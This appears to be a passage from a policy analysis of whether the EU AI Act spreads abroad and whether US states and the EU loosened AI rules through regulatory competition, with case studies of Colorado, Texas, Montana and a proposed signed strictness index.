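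A language model did the first coding, as in the MIT–CSET map. The foundation instructed it to answer only where a document gave explicit evidence, and analysts spot-checked at least 10 per cent of the sample. Companies could correct their own entries. These precautions are sensible, but citations are so rare that small errors matter. If the model wrongly recorded a citation for 1 per cent of the non-EU companies that made none, about 22 of the 96 would be false.

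The earlier edition also gives two figures for the share of companies that follow a named framework, 28.7 per cent and 13 per cent. Its industry figures are consistent only with the lower one. The rates were 34.4 per cent in communication services, 26.6 per cent in information technology, 24.1 per cent in finance, 9.7 per cent in industrials and 2.9 per cent in energy. Even if all six remaining industries had reached 15 per cent, which most did not, the overall rate would have been about 17 per cent.

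### Citing a law and applying it abroad

Hajdari writes that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but the data do not establish this, because a company's headquarters do not determine whether the Act binds it. A Californian firm that sells a hiring system in Spain must follow the EU's rules there, as Hajdari's article explains. In Greenleaf's terms, such a firm may be an example of EU law applying directly to a foreign company, without a Brussels effect through markets.

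A *de facto* effect would require the Californian firm to give customers in Texas or Brazil the same protections as Europeans, even though no law obliges it to. A statement like "we align our AI governance with the EU AI Act" doesn't show whether a firm does this. It could describe a worldwide policy, a compliance programme for European sales, or an intention to prepare for rules that do not yet apply. An opinion article on the same data, The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, notes that under earlier EU laws some American firms redesigned only the services they offered in Europe. Frankenreiter found the same pattern in privacy policies.

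Information technology firms accounted for almost 40 per cent of the non-EU companies that cited the Act, and British, Swiss and Norwegian firms for about 24 per cent. The foundation describes the effect as "not yet broad-based" and strongest where companies have the most commercial reason to align. These findings are consistent with companies complying only where they must to sell in the EU, but also with a wider effect.

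Non-EU companies that cited the Act did better than EU companies on strategy, board oversight and openness about data. This does not show that the Act improved them, because a large American software firm that mentions EU law probably also has a compliance department and an AI strategy, and would have had both without the Act. Results on practice were weaker. Only 12.4 per cent of all companies required a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how the review would operate.

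### Paperwork, models and the cost of two versions

Whether companies extend EU rules abroad depends largely on the cost of treating markets differently. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the effect less apparent for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media. Schwab and colleagues summarise an explanation from Joel Christoph, a researcher on AI policy. Companies rebuilt their data storage and processing systems to comply with the GDPR, and a weaker parallel system for other countries then made little economic sense. An AI provider can use the same trained model everywhere, but give European customers full risk assessments and others the minimum that local law requires. Writing two sets of documents costs little compared with training the model.

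Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, makes an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models, where EU rules might eventually require changes to the model itself. The EU could shape worldwide practice for these models if it specified its requirements early enough. Even with documents, Christoph adds, companies can choose to write a safety report for European regulators alone or one that regulators elsewhere could also use.

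M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, a research group on AI safety, makes the opposing argument about the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies can voluntarily use the Code to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of such models, and its chapter on safety and security applies to providers of models with systemic risk. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda argues that the Code would become the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model and not to the products built on it, and making a different model for each market would be too expensive.

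The two arguments are more compatible than they seem. A company will keep a separate version for the EU if avoiding the EU rule elsewhere gains it more than the second version costs. The table gives invented figures in millions of euros.

| EU requirement | Gain from avoiding it elsewhere | Cost of a second version | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed risk report | 1 | 0.3 | Apply in the EU only |
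| Filter that software can switch on by country | 20 | 1 | Apply in the EU only |
| Change made while training the model | 20 | 100 | Apply everywhere |

Christoph's general point covers the first row, and Iradukunda's covers the third. The second row is a problem for Iradukunda's argument, because a company can put some safety measures around a model instead of inside it. A filter that blocks answers about dangerous chemicals can run in one country and not in another, with the same underlying model. Evaluations and security measures do carry over, because a company that tests its model for the EU has tested the same model that Brazilians use, and a company that protects the model from theft protects it everywhere. The Code's copyright measures could also spread this way. If a developer leaves works out of its training data because European rights holders have objected, the resulting model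 lacks them in every country.

Companies may follow a practice worldwide for reasons that have little to do with the Code. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the EU finished the Code, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. California's 2025 law also requires large developers to publish such frameworks. Evaluations that companies already ran in 2024 are not evidence of EU influence in 2026. Writing a single report for both governments would also be harder than it sounds because, as Schwab and colleagues note, the California law and the EU Act define serious harm differently.

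In September 2026, Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act Provider Briefing* (2026) found that many of the issues most important to AI providers remained unclear, which weakens the claim that an early EU specification shapes models everywhere. Meta declined to sign the Code, so its behaviour could serve as a rough comparison with companies that signed, although a company that refuses probably differs from them in other ways too.

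Policy trackers also have trouble covering the Code. The OECD entry lists its testing and incident reporting measures and states that compliance with the Code creates a presumption of conformity with the Act. Article 53 of the Act gives that status to official European standards, but treats a code of practice only as a means of demonstrating compliance. A researcher who relied on the entry would therefore overstate the Code's legal force. The entry also doesn't show whether signatories apply the Code outside Europe.

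A researcher could test company behaviour directly by sending the same requests to an AI service from Germany and from Brazil, before and after an EU duty takes effect, and comparing refusals, labels and disclosures. The researcher could also compare the safety documents that the company publishes in each market. If a new label or refusal appeared in both countries when the EU duty began, and no Brazilian rule explained it, that would be much better evidence of a *de facto* effect than a citation in an annual report.

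## Evidence on regulatory competition

Regulatory competition can make rules looser as well as stricter, and since 2024 several governments have delayed, narrowed or replaced strict AI rules. To show that competition caused these changes, a researcher needs a measure of strictness that can both rise and fall, a date for every change (including delays and repeals), and evidence that the government was reacting to a rival.

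### What a test needs

The adoption-timing model cannot detect loosening, because a country leaves the data once it has adopted a policy. A test of competition needs a model of how strict each government is each year:

s(i,t) = a(i) + g(t) + ρ × Σ w(i,j) × s(j,t−1) + β × x(i,t−1) + error

- s(i,t) is the strictness of government i's rules in year t.
- a(i) and g(t) are separate effects for each government and each year, as in the car emission studies.
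- w(i,j) is large when i and j compete for the same companies.
- x stands for domestic conditions, such as a budget deficit.
- ρ is positive if governments loosen their rules after their rivals do, and tighten them after their rivals tighten.

Trackers of enacted laws have no s(i,t), because they do not record whether a law made the rules stricter. Montana's and Colorado's acts each add one to their state's total in the AI Index, but the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly limits regulation. It lets state and local governments restrict the lawful use of computing resources only where this is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. Its only duty on AI users is to write a risk management policy if an AI system controls critical infrastructure, and it sets no penalty for failing to do so.

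Even a careful reader can miscode this act. Stanford HAI reports that the act requires human override capabilities, but the enacted text does not. The mistake probably comes from an earlier version, whose title referred to "shutdown capabilities". The act also defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD's 2023 text, which the EU AI Act closely follows.

### Colorado: delay, then replacement

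Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 but sent lawmakers a letter of reservations. According to The Colorado Sun (2024), he worried about its effect on the state's technology industry and about a patchwork of state rules. The act required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

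In August 2025 Colorado Governor Jared Polis called a special session of the legislature, mainly to address a $783 million budget deficit. In his order, reproduced in the Colorado General Assembly's *Special Session Planning* (2025), he put the AI Act's cost to state agencies at nearly $5 million a year and asked for simpler rules or more time. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that lawmakers could not agree on new rules, so they postponed the Act's start to 30 June 2026.

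On 14 May 2026 Governor Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI act, which never took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new act drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, and sets penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It still requires technical documentation, notices to consumers, and an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision, and it gives consumers rights to correct data and request human review, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Until 2030 the attorney general must give companies 60 days to fix a violation, where a fix is possible, before suing.

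The new duties start on 1 January 2027, and the attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 keep that date. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

A tracker that lists every enacted document would show the act, the delay and the replacement as three Colorado laws. Digital Policy Alert splits the replacement across several entries. *Colorado Governor signed Act concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* codes it as a "non-discrimination requirement", and other entries code it as a "design requirement" and a "user/subject right". The entries give dates for each stage but have no field for whether the act is stricter or looser than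 the one it replaced. A map of non-discrimination requirements would therefore show Colorado adopting one in the same month that it repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

There is some evidence that competition mattered. Loeb & Loeb (2025) quotes a statement in favour of the delay about the need to "preserve Colorado's competitiveness". According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry said the 2024 act would make companies avoid the state. In February 2026 the data company Palantir, which employed about 500 people in Denver, moved its headquarters to Miami (CBS News, 2026). The Gazette's opinion piece *Palantir is leaving Colorado, more will follow* (2026) notes that Palantir's annual reports had listed the AI Act as a business risk, but that the company had given no official reason for leaving.

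The timing and the law's reach weaken this explanation. Palantir left six months after the delay, so its move could have influenced only the replacement. The act also covered decisions about people in Colorado, so a company that moved its headquarters to Florida but kept its Colorado customers would still have been covered. Business leaders cited a report that 98 companies had left Colorado or chosen other sites, but PYMNTS notes that this count starts in 2019, five years before the act, and that Polis disputed the wider claim of decline. The replacement also eased the rules for hospitals, landlords and other local users of AI, which cannot easily move.

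Cost and lobbying are better documented as causes. Federal pressure came later, when the president's executive order criticised the Colorado act in December 2025, after the delay but before the replacement. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to worries about overregulation, citing the federal campaign and the EU's May 2026 agreement to delay its own Act as examples. But the EU agreement came too late to prompt the rewrite. A federal court had already blocked enforcement of the 2024 act on 27 April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The court did not rule on the merits, and acted because a working group's bill was likely to replace the act (Arnold & Porter, 2026).

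### Texas: a change before passage

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act was signed in June 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Stanford HAI describes the original proposal as far broader. The final act dropped most duties on private companies and focused on uses such as behavioural manipulation and the production of child sexual abuse material. According to Arnold & Porter, discrimination now violates the act only if there is both intent and an adverse outcome.

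A count of enacted laws records one new Texas law in 2025 but not that it was narrowed from an earlier version. A tracker that follows bills from the first draft could also miss the narrowing, because the first version, HB 1709, and the version that passed, HB 149, were separate bills. Unless a coder linked them, the tracker would show one failed bill and one successful bill.

The case for competition here rests on timing and general mood. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, written in spring 2025, attributes a slowdown in state AI regulation to fear of geopolitical competition after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a prominent model, to President Trump's change of federal policy, and to sceptical governors. A Texas legislator could have had all of these in mind, but the rival in this account is China, not a neighbouring state that might attract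 Texan companies. All the states also learned of DeepSeek at the same time, so its release was a common exposure.

Some other states loosened their AI rules, and others tightened them. Utah narrowed its disclosure duties in 2025, while California, home to many of the largest AI companies, adopted detailed rules on automated decisions. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June 2026 states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning not to. This suggests that many states were not competing to loosen their rules.

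### The executive order against state laws

The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), dated 11 December 2025, describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allows, withhold some broadband funding from the states that have them. It also requested a recommendation for a national law that would not override state rules on child safety, most state rules on data centres, or state rules on states' own use of AI.

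The order itself repeals no state law and puts no duty on companies. Stanford HAI still lists it as an example of AI-related federal regulation for 2025, so it adds one to a count of regulations even though its purpose is to reduce them.

The order gives the clearest statement of a competitive motive of all these cases. President Trump also said, in a post quoted by ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*, that China would easily catch up without a single federal standard. But neither the order nor the post identifies a Chinese rule that had become looser. Competition in the sense of ρ requires a government to respond to rivals' rules, and a government that always prefers light regulation could give the same justification whatever China did. The order also gives other reasons, including what it calls ideological bias in state laws.

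For the states, the order is closer to coercion than competition. If a state weakened its AI law to keep its broadband money, a tracker would show it loosening along with others, but the cause would be the federal government. The pressure continued after Colorado changed its law. In July 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported a federal proposal that still named the state's repealed act. Congress has considered going further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state laws for three years. Opponents were still contesting the federal effort in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

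### The EU's postponement

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk duties but tightened some other rules. It banned AI tools for intimate and child abuse images and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. New systems have had to put machine-readable marks on synthetic content since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

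A tracker could code the Omnibus as one new EU regulation or leave it out as an amendment, but neither choice would record the delay. If the tracker gives the AI Act a single date of entry into force, it would also continue to show the high-risk duties as in force. It needs a separate start date for each group of duties and a record of both the old and new dates.

The proposal's history supports the official explanation that standards and national authorities were not ready. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes the Commission's version of November 2025, in which the duties would start six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. A government that wanted only to relieve companies would have had little reason to tie the delay to standards. But the final text dropped this link and fixed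 the start dates at December 2027 and August 2028, so companies keep the whole delay even if the standards arrive early. This change is weak evidence of a competitive motive, because fixed dates are also easier to plan for.

The American order of December 2025 cannot have prompted a delay proposed a month earlier, although US deregulation earlier that year might have. Evidence of competition would be a Commission document or negotiating record that gave a rival's looser rules as a reason for the delay. The recital that mentions competitiveness does not give this reason.

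### A small signed index

A signed index gives points to rules that restrict AI and takes points away for rules that restrict regulators. The version below scores only the rules at issue in these cases, so it leaves out the parts of the EU AI Act that the Omnibus neither delayed nor added. The score is the sum of three parts:

- *Scope*: 1 for a few uses or facilities, 2 for many sectors.
- *Duty*: 1 for disclosure, records, written policies or consumer requests, and 2 for a ban or a duty to prevent harm. For rules that restrict regulators, 1 means official pressure and 2 a binding limit.
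- *Sanction*: 0 for none in the text, 1 for fixed fines or lost funding, 2 for fines linked to worldwide turnover.

| Rule | Scope | Duty | Sanction | Score | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | 2 | 2 | 2 | +6 | 2024 | From December 2027 |
| Colorado act of 2024 | 2 | 2 | 1 | +5 | May 2024 | Never |
| Montana, limit on government | 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 | April 2025 | April 2025 |
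| Montana, risk policy | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 | April 2025 | April 2025 |
| Texas act | 1 | 2 | 1 | +4 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| US executive order | 2 | 1 | 1 | −4 | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Colorado act of 2026 | 2 | 1 | 1 | +4 | May 2026 | January 2027 |
| EU ban on AI tools for intimate and child abuse images | 1 | 2 | 2 | +5 | July 2026 | December 2026 |

Colorado's August 2025 delay has no separate score because it changed only a date. A simple count includes it with the other seven documents.

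| At the end of the year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents adopted | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Index of adopted rules | 11 | 9 | 13 |
| Index of rules in force | 0 | −6 | 3 |

In 2025 the number of documents tripled, while the index fell both for adopted rules and for rules in force. The rise in 2026 comes from the EU's new ban, which outweighs the small drop in Colorado. If Colorado and the EU had kept their original rules and dates, the index of rules in force would have been 9 at the end of 2026 instead of 3. Colorado went from one document to three, while its score for adopted rules fell from 5 to 4 and its score for rules in force stayed at zero.

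### Objections to the index

The weights are arbitrary. Adding the parts gives the EU's narrow ban on image tools 5 points and its whole high-risk regime 6, and scores that close are hard to defend. Multiplying them gives 4 and 8, but gives Montana's limit on government zero because it has no penalty, even though a court could use it to strike down a regulation.

The codes also depend on judgements that the final curve does not show. The executive order could reasonably score zero, since it changes no company's duties. The table shows how much these two choices matter.

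| Version of the index | Adopted rules, end of 2024 | Adopted rules, end of 2025 | Rules in force, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts added | 11 | 9 | −6 |
| Parts added, executive order scored 0 | 11 | 13 | −2 |
| Parts multiplied | 12 | 12 | −2 |
| Parts multiplied, executive order scored 0 | 12 | 14 | 0 |

Whether adopted rules became stricter or looser in 2025 depends entirely on the scoring, so neither result is a reliable finding. The last column is more robust, since the rules in force score zero or below in all four versions. A simple count also involves judgement, because it scores every document +1. With an index, critics can at least change a score and recalculate, if its makers publish the components as well as the total.

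Enforcement is a harder problem, because two governments with the same score could treat companies very differently, and weak enforcement is itself a way to compete. Colorado's attorney general released the draft rules with a letter promising to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that the promise does not bind future decisions. In the EU, enforcement can begin only once member states have set up their supervisory authorities (Data Protection Report, 2026).

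Defenders of an index can reply that it measures what legislatures decided, which is the right measure for a study of legislation. They could add a separate enforcement score based on inspections and penalties, but that data won't exist for most of these rules for years. Including a guess about future enforcement would make the score look more complete without making it more accurate.
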